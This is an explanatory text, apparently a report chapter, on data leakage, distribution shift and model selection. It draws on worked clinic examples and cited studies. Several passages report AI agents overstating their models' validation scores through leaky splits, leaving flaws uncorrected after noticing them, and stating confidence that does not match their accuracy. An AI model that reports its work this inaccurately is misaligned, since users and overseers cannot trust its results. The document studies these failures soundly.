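Some leaks happen when an analyst prepares the data before splitting them into training and test sets. If the clinic fills in missing ages with the average age of all 4,000 records, the test records slightly influence the training data. Another common step replaces each patient's postcode with the share of appointments missed by patients who live there. If a postcode occurs only once in the records, this share is the outcome of that one appointment, so the model's input contains the answer.

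These leaks differ greatly in how much they change a model's score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds on eight datasets, running a leaky and a clean version of each analysis on the same split. Replacing categories with their average outcomes before the split raised AUC by 2.42 points on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Filling in missing values or rescaling numbers before the split made almost no difference.

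Duplicates are a second source, whether the same record appears in both the training and test sets or different records of the same person do. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examined a 2021 paper on recognising gestures in drone footage to help rescue drones communicate with people. The researchers filmed six people, used 90% of the data for training and reported about 99% accuracy on the rest. Varga argues that they probably split the footage frame by frame, so that all six people appeared in both sets. If so, the test measured how well the model recognises gestures made by those six people, not by the strangers a rescue drone would encounter.

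Data from the future can also leak the answer. If the clinic trains on appointments from March and tests on appointments from February, the model may benefit from something that happened in between, such as a bus strike. Overlapping outcomes can leak it too. When each outcome is a share's performance over the next 20 days, the outcomes for neighbouring dates have many days in common, so a random split puts part of the answer in the training data.

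In the last kind of leak, one of the inputs encodes the target. Suppose the clinic's table has a column for follow-up letters, which staff send after most missed appointments and occasionally by mistake. An AutoML search tries one model without this column and one with it. With invented numbers, the results for 1,000 appointments, 200 of them missed, might be:

| Model | Errors in validation | Absences caught in validation | Errors in deployment | Absences caught in deployment |
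|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the letter column | 16% | 60 | 16% | 60 |
| With the letter column | 1.8% | 190 | 20% | 0 |

The search picks the second model because its validation score is far better. But when the clinic predicts tomorrow's absences, nobody has sent any letters about them yet. The column is empty for every patient, so the model predicts that they will all come. An untouched test set would not have revealed this, because the old test records contain the letters too.

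*LeakBench* (2026) found the same problem with agents that build clinical models. Agents and AutoML systems that aimed for the highest score chose variables that leaked the outcome. In one case, the apparent score was 0.28, and it fell to 0.14 without the leaks. (The score, called AUPRC, rewards finding the true cases with few false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

### Leaks and other errors in agents' work

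People made these mistakes long before agents did. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 papers that documented errors in 329 studies across 17 fields. All 20 papers described leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan did not search systematically, so they treat the count as a lower bound.

Agents may have learned some bad practices from human code. Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026), in *SEMPIPES*, often saw agents combine the training and test data before rescaling them or filling in missing values. This is common in code written for Kaggle competitions, where the test cases are known in advance and only the score on them matters. In real use, future cases, such as a patient who books next week, are not available in advance. Ovcharenko et al. identify three examples each from AIDE and another system, in what they call a superficial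 check, so the frequency is unknown. The damage may also be small, since these steps changed the scores little in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*.

Splitting the data badly can do much more harm. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built models of disguised market data with overlapping 20-day outcomes and estimated how well the models would perform. Agents overstated their score by more than 0.2 in 26 of the 28 runs that validated on randomly chosen periods. Agents running Anthropic's Sonnet model validated this way in 18 of 35 runs, compared with 5 runs for the larger Opus and none for Fable. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and kept neighbouring periods apart.

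Broader surveys of agents' errors count more than leakage. *DSAEval* (2026) gave 13 language models 641 data-science problems and used two other models to grade the results. Among 8,308 runs with less than full marks, the graders cited these weaknesses, often several in the same run:

| Weakness | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did not cover everything the task required | 52.1% |
| Charts or interpretation of results | 41.8% |
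| Understanding of the data | 39.2% |
| Method or statistical reasoning | 35.3% |
| Preparation of the data and inputs | 29.6% |
| Training, validation or choice of measure | 19.5% |

For image tasks, the share with faults in training, validation or measurement was 38.2%. Only six valid runs got full marks, so these rates are close to the rates for all runs. Many of the weaknesses must have been minor, since the best model averaged 8.2 out of 10. Several of the models are about a year old.

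Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 research tasks based on published science. They report circular validation, in which a test assumes what it is supposed to establish, in 69.0% of cases. In 72.1%, the code did not match the stated method, and in 82.5%, the agent left a flaw uncorrected after recognising it. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, scoring 0.75 where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the tasks had no measurable target, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary prediction problems.

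An agent can also use sound methods on the wrong records. In one *Argo-Bench* (2026) task, agents had to judge whether a company's discount offers had paid off among members and non-members. Members whose card was declined lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed in the company's records for weeks. To answer correctly, an agent had to work out who was a member when the company sent the offer, and only three of the models did. Agents were also overconfident in their forecasts on this benchmark. Their 80% intervals contained the true value only 44.8% of the time.

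Leakage also affects the benchmarks that test agents. Jin and colleagues distinguish a leak inside an agent's solution from a leak in the test, such as access to winning solutions to the competition the agent is attempting. Some agents draw on collections of advice from Kaggle, and their developers typically do not report whether they removed the test competitions from these collections. Ovcharenko and colleagues note that GPT-4o, an older model, won no medals in MLE-bench competitions launched after 2022. It may have memorised solutions to the earlier competitions, or the later ones may have been harder.

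### Which of these failures better systems can remove

Leakage seems to come from a lack of skill. A competent analyst can see from the data description that the 20-day outcomes overlap, and avoids a split that leaks. The financial study supports this view. Its most careful model never used the leaky split, and when the instructions prescribed a split with a gap between periods, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049. That one-sentence instruction helped nearly as much as using a better model and cost less, since a Fable run cost 15 times as much as a Sonnet run.

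Separate checks work too. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes an agent that audits other agents' work. In a competition on earthquake signals, the auditor noticed that an agent had validated on random pieces of a time series, and that agent switched to a split by time. *LeakBench* also reports repairs after automatic feedback, in small experiments. When Varga gave six language models the gesture paper, all six identified the split as the likely flaw. But the prompt asked whether the results were free of leakage, and Varga included no sound papers for comparison. The models might have flagged those too. The 82.5% rate in Fei and colleagues' study is another reason for caution, because an agent that spots a leak still has to fix it.

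No single check catches all of these problems. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose altering the data in reasonable ways to test whether an agent can tell signal from noise. One simple alteration would be to shuffle the clinic's outcomes so that nothing predicts them. If an agent still reports a good model, its code probably leaks the outcomes, for example by averaging them over postcodes before splitting the data. But this test would miss the leak from the follow-up letters, because shuffling also breaks the link between the letters and the outcomes.

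Finding that leak requires knowing when staff fill in the column. An agent can guess this from a name like "follow_up_letter", and a timestamp would confirm it. If the column is called "status_3" and has no documentation, even an excellent agent can only suspect a leak because the column predicts so well. A receptionist could quickly supply the missing information.

Selection bias is mostly a problem that skill cannot solve. A good system would notice that 400 applicants have no outcome and would report a range of 6% to 46% instead of a default rate of 10%. It could also state which assumptions lead to 15.6%. But neither software nor people can determine from the existing data how often the refused applicants would default. An experienced loan officer has never seen them repay or default either. The officer may remember why the lender refused them, which would show whether the first assumption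 is reasonable, but only new outcomes, such as those from a trial with random approvals, can reveal their default rate.

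## Kinds of distribution shift and what unlabelled data can reveal about them

The lender in the last example had no outcomes for the applicants it refused. When a model moves to a new population, or its old population changes, all the new outcomes are missing at first. Only unlabelled data, the inputs of new cases without their outcomes, is available straight away. For example, a clinic knows today which patients have a fever but may wait days for a laboratory to report which of them have flu.

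Unlabelled data can show that the patients have changed. It is harder to tell whether the model still works, because that depends on why they changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the clinic wants to predict which patients with a cough have flu. In last year's records, half of these patients had flu. Of those with flu, 90% had a fever, compared with 20% of the others. A simple model predicts flu whenever the patient has a fever. It is wrong about 10% of the patients with flu and 20% of the rest, so its error rate is 15%.

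This month, the share of patients with a fever has risen from 55% to 76%. To describe the possible reasons, let $x$ be the inputs, $y$ the outcome, $S$ the original population and $T$ the new one. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits up in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not:

$$P_T(x)\neq P_S(x),\qquad P_T(y\mid x)=P_S(y\mid x).$$

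This would happen if a telephone helpline began sending more people with a fever to the clinic. The clinic would see more patients with a fever, but each would be as likely to have flu as before.

In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with the same outcome look as they did before:

$$P_T(y)\neq P_S(y),\qquad P_T(x\mid y)=P_S(x\mid y).$$

This would happen if flu spread through the town. More patients would have flu, but 90% of them would still have a fever.

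The third kind is a change in the input-outcome relation itself:

$$P_T(y\mid x)\neq P_S(y\mid x).$$

A second virus that causes fevers would have this effect, because a fever would become weaker evidence of flu. Researchers call such a change over time concept drift.

The third definition overlaps with the second. If flu spread until 76% of patients had a fever, the share of feverish patients with flu would rise from 82% to 95%, so $P(y\mid x)$ would change too. Researchers treat label shift separately because the new $P(y\mid x)$ can be calculated from the old records and the new share of patients with flu.

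### Reweighting the old records

Importance weighting estimates a model's error in the new population by counting some old records more than others. The lender did this when it counted each approved applicant with irregular earnings as four people. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, the usual version gives more weight to inputs that have become more common, and assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same. Under covariate shift, the expected loss of a model $f$ is

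$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome:

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The clinic can calculate the first set of weights directly. Patients with a fever get a weight of 0.76/0.55 = 1.38, and those without one get 0.24/0.45 = 0.53. For the second set, it needs $\pi$, the new share of patients with flu, which it can find by solving $0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.76$. This gives $\pi=0.8$, so patients with flu get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

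| Patients in the old records | Share | Model's prediction | Weight, covariate shift | Weight, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu and fever | 45% | Right | 1.38 | 1.6 |
| Flu, no fever | 5% | Wrong | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Fever, no flu | 10% | Wrong | 1.38 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 40% | Right | 0.53 | 0.4 |

The weighted errors add up to about 16.5% under covariate shift and 12.0% under label shift. The model's error rate has therefore risen if the helpline explains the extra fevers, and fallen if a flu outbreak does.

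The second virus would be worse still. If half the patients have flu, as before, but 62% of the others now have a fever, then 76% of all patients again have a fever and the model's error rate is 36%. Neither set of weights would give that error rate, because the old records contain nothing about the new virus.

In all three cases, the clinic sees that 76% of its patients have a fever. Data on a million more patients would make this percentage more precise but wouldn't explain it.

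Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation. If 95% of patients had a fever, pure label shift would be impossible, since only 90% would have one even if everybody had flu. Models with many inputs allow more checks of this kind. But unlabelled data cannot rule out covariate shift if every kind of new patient also appears in the old records, because covariate shift holds fixed only the link between inputs and outcome, which cannot be seen without labels. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes types of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Its method avoids assuming a type, but it needs extra information about the outcomes, in the form of two unlabelled groups from the new population, one in which the outcome is more common than in the other.

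### Why no method works for every shift

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Suppose we know the old distribution $P_S(x,y)$ and the new distribution of inputs $P_T(x)$ exactly, as if we had unlimited data. Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, we can work out a model's accuracy on the new data if and only if these two distributions uniquely determine $P_T(y\mid x)$.

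Anyone who knows how common each input is, and how likely each outcome is for that input, can calculate how often any model will be right.

For the other direction, suppose two different relations fit everything that is known. Consider a model that predicts flu for exactly those inputs where the first relation makes flu more likely than the second does. This model is more accurate if the first relation is true than if the second is, so its accuracy remains unknown. The proposition covers models in general, but a particular model could be equally accurate under both relations.

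Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best model. Both require $P_T(y\mid x)$, and the best model predicts the more likely outcome for each input under that distribution.

Without assumptions about the model, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). A method that returns 16.5% for the clinic is right in the helpline case but wrong in the outbreak case. Garg and colleagues give an example in which a continuous input follows a separate bell curve for each outcome. Even someone who knows that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift can't tell from the inputs which one occurred, and the two give different error rates.

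Methods therefore have to assume that something stays the same. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed when the new distribution can differ arbitrarily from the old one. Several changes can also happen at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* considers cases where the population and the quality of the data both change. At the clinic, a faulty thermometer could account for some of the new fevers and the helpline for the rest.

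### Impossibility theorems for adapting a model

Someone might hope to skip the estimate and simply adapt the model to the new inputs. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this work:

1. The shift is a covariate shift.
2. The inputs in the two populations are similar.
3. At least one model of the type under consideration has a low error in both populations.

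They proved that the first assumption and only one of the other two are not enough. In both cases, for any algorithm and any finite amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data, there is a problem on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a model that is wrong at least half the time. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact statements.

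An example adapted from the survey shows why the third assumption matters. The clinic's old records contain only patients with odd registration numbers, none of whom had flu. The new patients all have even numbers, and all of them have flu. This is technically a covariate shift, because the rule "odd numbers have no flu, even numbers do" holds for both groups. Both groups' numbers also span the same range. But if the clinic only considers models that predict flu for patients whose numbers fall below some cutoff, the best model for the old records predicts that nobody has flu, and it is wrong about every new patient.

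The second and third assumptions together do guarantee a reasonable result, even without the first. If $h_S^*$ is the best model for the old population, its error in the new one satisfies

$$R_T(h_S^*)\le R_T(\mathcal{H})+\lambda+d,$$

where $R_T(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest error that any model of this type can achieve in the new population, and $d$ measures how different the inputs are. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve across both populations. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate $d$. Estimating $\lambda$ usually requires some new outcomes, which are what the clinic lacks.

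Reweighting the training data can also backfire. Suppose the ages in the clinic's old records are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients under 70 always kept their appointments, those aged 70 to 90 always missed them, and those over 90 always kept them because relatives brought them. The clinic considers only models that predict attendance below some cutoff age and absence above it. The best cutoff is 70, which is wrong only about the over-90s, who make up 10% of patients.

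The clinic then takes on a care home where everyone is over 90. Reweighting makes the algorithm concentrate on that age group and move the cutoff to 100, so it predicts all the residents will attend. If staff bring the residents, reweighting turns a model that was always wrong into one that is always right, and if nobody brings them, it does the opposite. The old records and the residents' ages are the same in both cases. Ben David and colleagues conclude that reweighting "cannot be trusted" in the sense that it can greatly help on one task and greatly harm another that looks identical beforehand.

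### What a few new outcomes are worth

A small number of new outcomes can help distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well, however much of that data there is. Of 100 patients with a fever tested at the clinic, about 82 should have flu if the helpline explains the rise, 95 if flu has spread, and 59 if a second virus is responsible. One hundred tests would usually be enough to tell these explanations apart.

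Redko and colleagues describe an even starker case, from a 2012 theorem by Ben-David and Urner. Only two models are possible, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no, and one of them is perfect for the new population. A single new outcome would reveal which. Without it, an algorithm needs at least

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,N}$$

records, counting both old and new ones, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs, $\varepsilon$ the error it may make and $\delta$ the chance that it fails. With 40 yes-or-no inputs there are about $10^{12}$ possible combinations. An algorithm that is to have an error of at most 5%, with 95% probability, would then need more than 900,000 records in the worst case.

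### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

These theorems describe the worst case, and real shifts may be milder. Many models produce a confidence score with each prediction, and these scores are available without outcomes.

The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. Suppose the flu model's confidence matches the old records, so it is 82% for patients with a fever and 89% for patients without one. Its average confidence this month then implies an error rate of 16.5%, which is the error rate under covariate shift. The method would give the same estimate during an outbreak of flu or of the second virus, because the inputs are the same.

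Garg and colleagues propose a better method, average thresholded confidence. If a model is right on 850 of 1,000 old validation cases, the method finds the confidence level that exactly 850 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.70. It then counts how many new cases exceed 0.70. If 780 out of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method assumes that the same threshold will work in the new population.

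They tested it on a range of image and text datasets, using the true outcomes only to check the estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after they had calibrated the models' confidence on old data:

| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
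| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects, same varieties as in training | 17.2 | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new varieties | 31.5 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The importance weighting here calculated its weights from the model's confidence alone. Thresholded confidence did best in every row, and on the first three datasets it was accurate enough to be useful. It did much worse on new varieties of objects, which would include canoes for a model that had learned "boat" only from yachts. An 18-point error could make a failing model look acceptable. Garg and colleagues also show that, in a simple artificial problem, the method overestimates accuracy if the clearest examples of each class disappear.

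Another approach compares the predictions of several models, assuming they disagree more as they make more mistakes. This fails when the models make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. It suggests checking a model against a foundation model (a large general-purpose model trained on broad data), which generally gave better estimates than other methods. The improvement comes from outside knowledge, so it doesn't conflict with Proposition 1.

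### Performance before and after a shift

Evidence also suggests that many real shifts follow a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and measured their accuracy before and after various shifts. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other after a standard transformation, the models often lay close to a straight line, so the drop in accuracy was predictable, though often large. On satellite images from later years, the old accuracy explained 98.4% of the variation in the new accuracy.

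Drawing this line normally requires outcomes from the new population. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes Baek and colleagues' discovery that when models' accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require outcomes, so the line can be estimated without them. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. If we leave out the transformation, the line through these points predicts that a model with 86% accuracy on old cases will have 74% on new ones.

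The pattern has important exceptions. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests, models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in their training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. The shift came mainly from differences in staining and imaging.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can reverse when the training labels contain errors and the inputs include many irrelevant features, so that models with better scores before the shift do worse after it. When models rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere, the agreement method overestimates how well they will do. *Accuracy on the Curve* finds that such models agree more often than their accuracy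 warrants.

Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* finds large, coherent groups of cases for which the usual pattern does not hold. For example, MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there looked good.

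Most of this evidence concerns images, which may be an easier case. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that people label a picture the same way wherever it was taken, so image datasets mostly undergo covariate shift. Tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome, as the clinic's table leaves out the second virus. When these variables change, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome changes too.

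Even so, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that accuracy before and after a shift is also related in tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81 across its models and tasks. Methods designed to withstand shift narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but by lowering accuracy in the original population rather than raising it in the new one. The gap tended to be larger where the share of each outcome had changed more. The correlation alone does not establish whether accuracy before a shift is a good enough guide for choosing between models.

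### Tabular foundation models under shift

Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to building a model from scratch for each table. Developers train them on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The model then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. One might expect such broad training to help the model cope better with shift.

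In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift datasets. The tasks were to predict whether people would repay a line of credit, whether children had raised blood lead levels, and whether Americans would vote. In the voting task, for example, the labelled rows came from other regions and the new cases from the South. Two of the models needed too much computing power for the voting data.

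Loza and colleagues report that AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, dropped by 0.003 to 0.060 from the original population to the new one, with the largest drops for lead and the smallest for voting. Models with a higher AUC in the original population usually also had a higher AUC in the new one, as was true of older methods. Training on real tables instead of artificial ones did not make the drops smaller.

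These drops are small compared with the worst case. In the flu example, the second virus would lower the AUC by 0.21, from 0.85 to 0.64. But AUC misses some effects of a shift. It depends only on what the cases with each outcome look like, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged, even though the error rate may change a great deal. The study classes the shift in the credit data as label shift, so the fall in AUC there suggests that something else changed as well, unless it was due to chance. The credit test included only 278 cases from the original population, too few to measure a difference of a few hundredths reliably. Loza and colleagues also state that every model got worse after a shift, but mention elsewhere that a few did slightly better.

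*Beyond IID* (2026), a larger comparison, tested three tabular foundation models against eight traditional models on 142 datasets. The foundation models did best on small tables and on tables where new cases resembled old ones. They remained competitive when new cases came from a later period, but fell behind traditional models when new cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The comparison ranks the models but does not measure how much each model's performance fell under each shift.

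### Agents that look for missing information

The impossibility results apply to a system that has only the old records and the new inputs. An agent may be able to get more information. At the clinic, it could read public health reports about flu, find the helpline's new referral policy, or ask for laboratory tests.

Wang, Liu and colleagues made a general case for this approach in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (May 2026). They argue that adjusting a model has a limit, which they call the parameter coverage ceiling. Some questions depend on information in neither the model nor the new inputs, such as events after training or the contents of a private document. Retraining the model on the new inputs cannot supply the answer. An agent can instead search for the information, use a tool, decline to answer, or pass the question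 to a person. By their definition, an agent must also diagnose the shift, choose between several responses, and check the result.

The argument is conceptual. Its formal result is that a system with extra resources can handle everything the model could, plus whatever the resources add, which Wang and colleagues call "tautological by design". They respond to seven objections. One is that larger models will solve the problem, and they reply that scaling cannot give a model facts that appeared after its training. They concede that agents can retrieve the wrong document or compound their errors over several steps. They also withdraw an earlier claim that the agent approach includes everything model-based methods can do, because an agent cannot change how developers trained its model.

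Their proposal requires the agent to diagnose the kind of shift before choosing a response, but Garg and colleagues' result means that the new inputs may not be enough to identify the shift. The clinic's agent would have to look for outside evidence before it knew which kind of shift it had.

The agent might also never start looking, because Wang and colleagues suggest saving time by running the full process only when an input appears unfamiliar. No single patient with a fever is unusual, and only the share of such patients has changed, so an agent that considered patients one at a time would miss the shift. It would need some form of drift detection that compares groups of patients over time.

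Finally, the agent can only find information that exists. If no one has tested any patients since the fevers increased, searching will not reveal how many have flu, though the agent could still recommend testing 100 of them.

### New tasks are different from new data

Agents also face another kind of shift, in which the tasks change. For example, an agent developed on medical research might have to work on physics. Success there would show that its skills carry over, but not that a model it built last year still works on this year's patients.

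Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, measured this kind of shift in June 2026. Their CORE-Bench tests ask an agent to reproduce the results of a published study from its code and data. The main version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. CORE-Bench OOD has 19 tasks, ten from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".)

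Twelve versions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored between 84% and 100% on CORE-Bench OOD, and two of them solved every task. The versions differed in their language model, reasoning effort and use of helper agents. Their average score was 91%, compared with 94% on CORE-Bench v1.1.

The agents' skills therefore seem to carry over well to new fields, although 19 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Even for an agent that solved all 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%. The researchers also removed five tasks as faulty after examining the ones agents got wrong. This was reasonable, but checking only failures may raise the scores slightly.

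These tasks give the agent the kind of information whose absence makes distribution shift hard for a predictive model. An agent that has never seen a particular physics study still receives the study's code and data, and can run the code to find the answer. The flu model receives a patient's temperature, and no computation on that temperature can show whether a new virus has arrived.

Users also could not rely on these agents' confidence to estimate their accuracy on new tasks. Nadgir and colleagues asked five of the agents how confident they were in their answers to v1.1 tasks. The agents' confidence averaged 32%, but they were right 93% of the time. Their confidence was also no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so thresholded confidence would be of little use.

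## Why a validation score can select the wrong model

Choosing the model with the best validation score works if that model is also the best in deployment, even if the score is far too optimistic. For example, if every model's error rate rises by ten percentage points at a new branch of the clinic, the model with the best validation score is still the best choice.

A validation score selects the wrong model when the models rank differently in deployment than they did on the validation data. Several models may tie on the validation data, leaving the choice between them to chance. The data may shift in a way that favours a different model from the one that scored best. A long search may also find a model whose validation score is mostly luck.

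### Models that tie

Suppose the clinic's patients who live far away are also the ones who come by bus, and they miss more appointments than others. A model can then predict absences equally well from the distance or from the bus. At the new branch, many bus passengers live nearby and many distant patients drive. An analyst trains the same neural network three times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training records. With invented error rates, the result might be:

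| Training run | Input the model relies on | Errors in validation | Errors at the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | Distance | 14.1% | 25% |
| Seed 2 | Both | 14.0% | 20% |
| Seed 3 | Bus | 14.1% | 15% |

The search keeps the second run because it made one fewer error on 1,000 validation records, even though the third run is much better at the new branch.

This is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified as a key reason why models fail in deployment. (A journal published the work in 2022.) They define a pipeline as underspecified if it could return many models with similar expected loss on the population it was built on. With $R_S(f)$ for that loss and $\varepsilon$ for a negligible difference, these models form the set

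$$\mathcal{F}^{*}=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\; R_S(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_S(g)+\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

A search that uses only validation scores picks arbitrarily among the models in $\mathcal{F}^{*}$, which is a problem when those models behave differently in deployment. Other researchers had studied such sets under names like "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity" before D'Amour and colleagues showed that they occur in a wide range of practical pipelines.

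A simple model of an epidemic shows how a tie arises. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ the number of days they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with 2 days. Both pairs of values fit the early cases equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' example, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on where the fitting algorithm happened to start.

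To look for the same problem in larger models, they ran a training pipeline many times, changing only the random seed or another detail that should not matter. They checked that the resulting models scored about equally on ordinary held-out data, then measured how much their results varied on stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour that validation does not cover. A test that was simply hard would lower every model's score by about the same amount, so large differences between the models show that the behaviour depends on those arbitrary details.

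The image study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained with a different random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

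The medical study used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, differing only in the random starting point of their last stage of training. Their AUC varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and sample size alone does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on non-British participants. Choosing the best model for one group therefore hardly helped in choosing the best one for the other.

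Later experiments also show that small random differences in training affect scores more on data from new sources than on the original data. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, tumours and skin lesions, and scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. When they repeated one training run with the same seed, leaving some randomness uncontrolled, the validation score changed by 0.004, but the scores on images from other institutions changed by up to 0.013. The scores of the tissue-image models in Miller and colleagues' study varied much more at a new hospital, but those models differed in more than their seeds.

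An AutoML search also varies algorithms and settings, so it probably finds more models with nearly equal validation scores than these experiments did. D'Amour and colleagues expect this and consider their own results an underestimate. They also warn that averaging such models, as some AutoML systems do, may work less well than choosing one carefully, because some of them perform badly in deployment.

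### Ties and structural conflicts

A model can also fail in deployment because learning the wrong behaviour improves its score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect what the doctors knew, so a model has to use them to get the best validation score. They will be missing when the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient. The follow-up letters in the clinic's records, a case of leakage, create the same structural conflict between the training data and the model's use.

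Retraining with several seeds helps distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. If the ink marks are the problem, every copy will rely on them and fail in the same way, whereas an underspecified pipeline will produce some copies that fail and others that don't. A real project may have both problems.

The difference matters because underspecification can sometimes be fixed without lowering the validation score. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and all had similar scores. When the researchers altered the times of day in the test records and removed some of the blood tests, the scores fell and spread out. Hospitals usually order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test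 partly reflects how the staff judge the patient's condition. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day matched the original validation score, so the pipeline could have left this input out with no apparent loss.

In a structural conflict, the safer model scores lower on validation, so an automated search will reject it unless someone changes the data or the metric.

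### Shifts that reverse the order

A shift can also reverse a clear ranking. Suppose 80% of patients at the current clinic are under 65, compared with 30% at the new branch. With invented error rates, two models might compare as follows:

| Model | Errors, under 65 | Errors, 65 and over | Errors in validation | Errors at the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 32% | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| B | 14% | 16% | 14.4% | 15.4% |

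Model A wins in validation because it is better for younger patients, and loses at the branch because most patients there are older.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew attention to model selection under shift in 2020 with DomainBed, a set of tests for methods meant to handle new sources of data. According to Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, the main finding was that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised methods when researchers chose settings consistently for every method. How researchers selected a model could matter more than the method they were testing.

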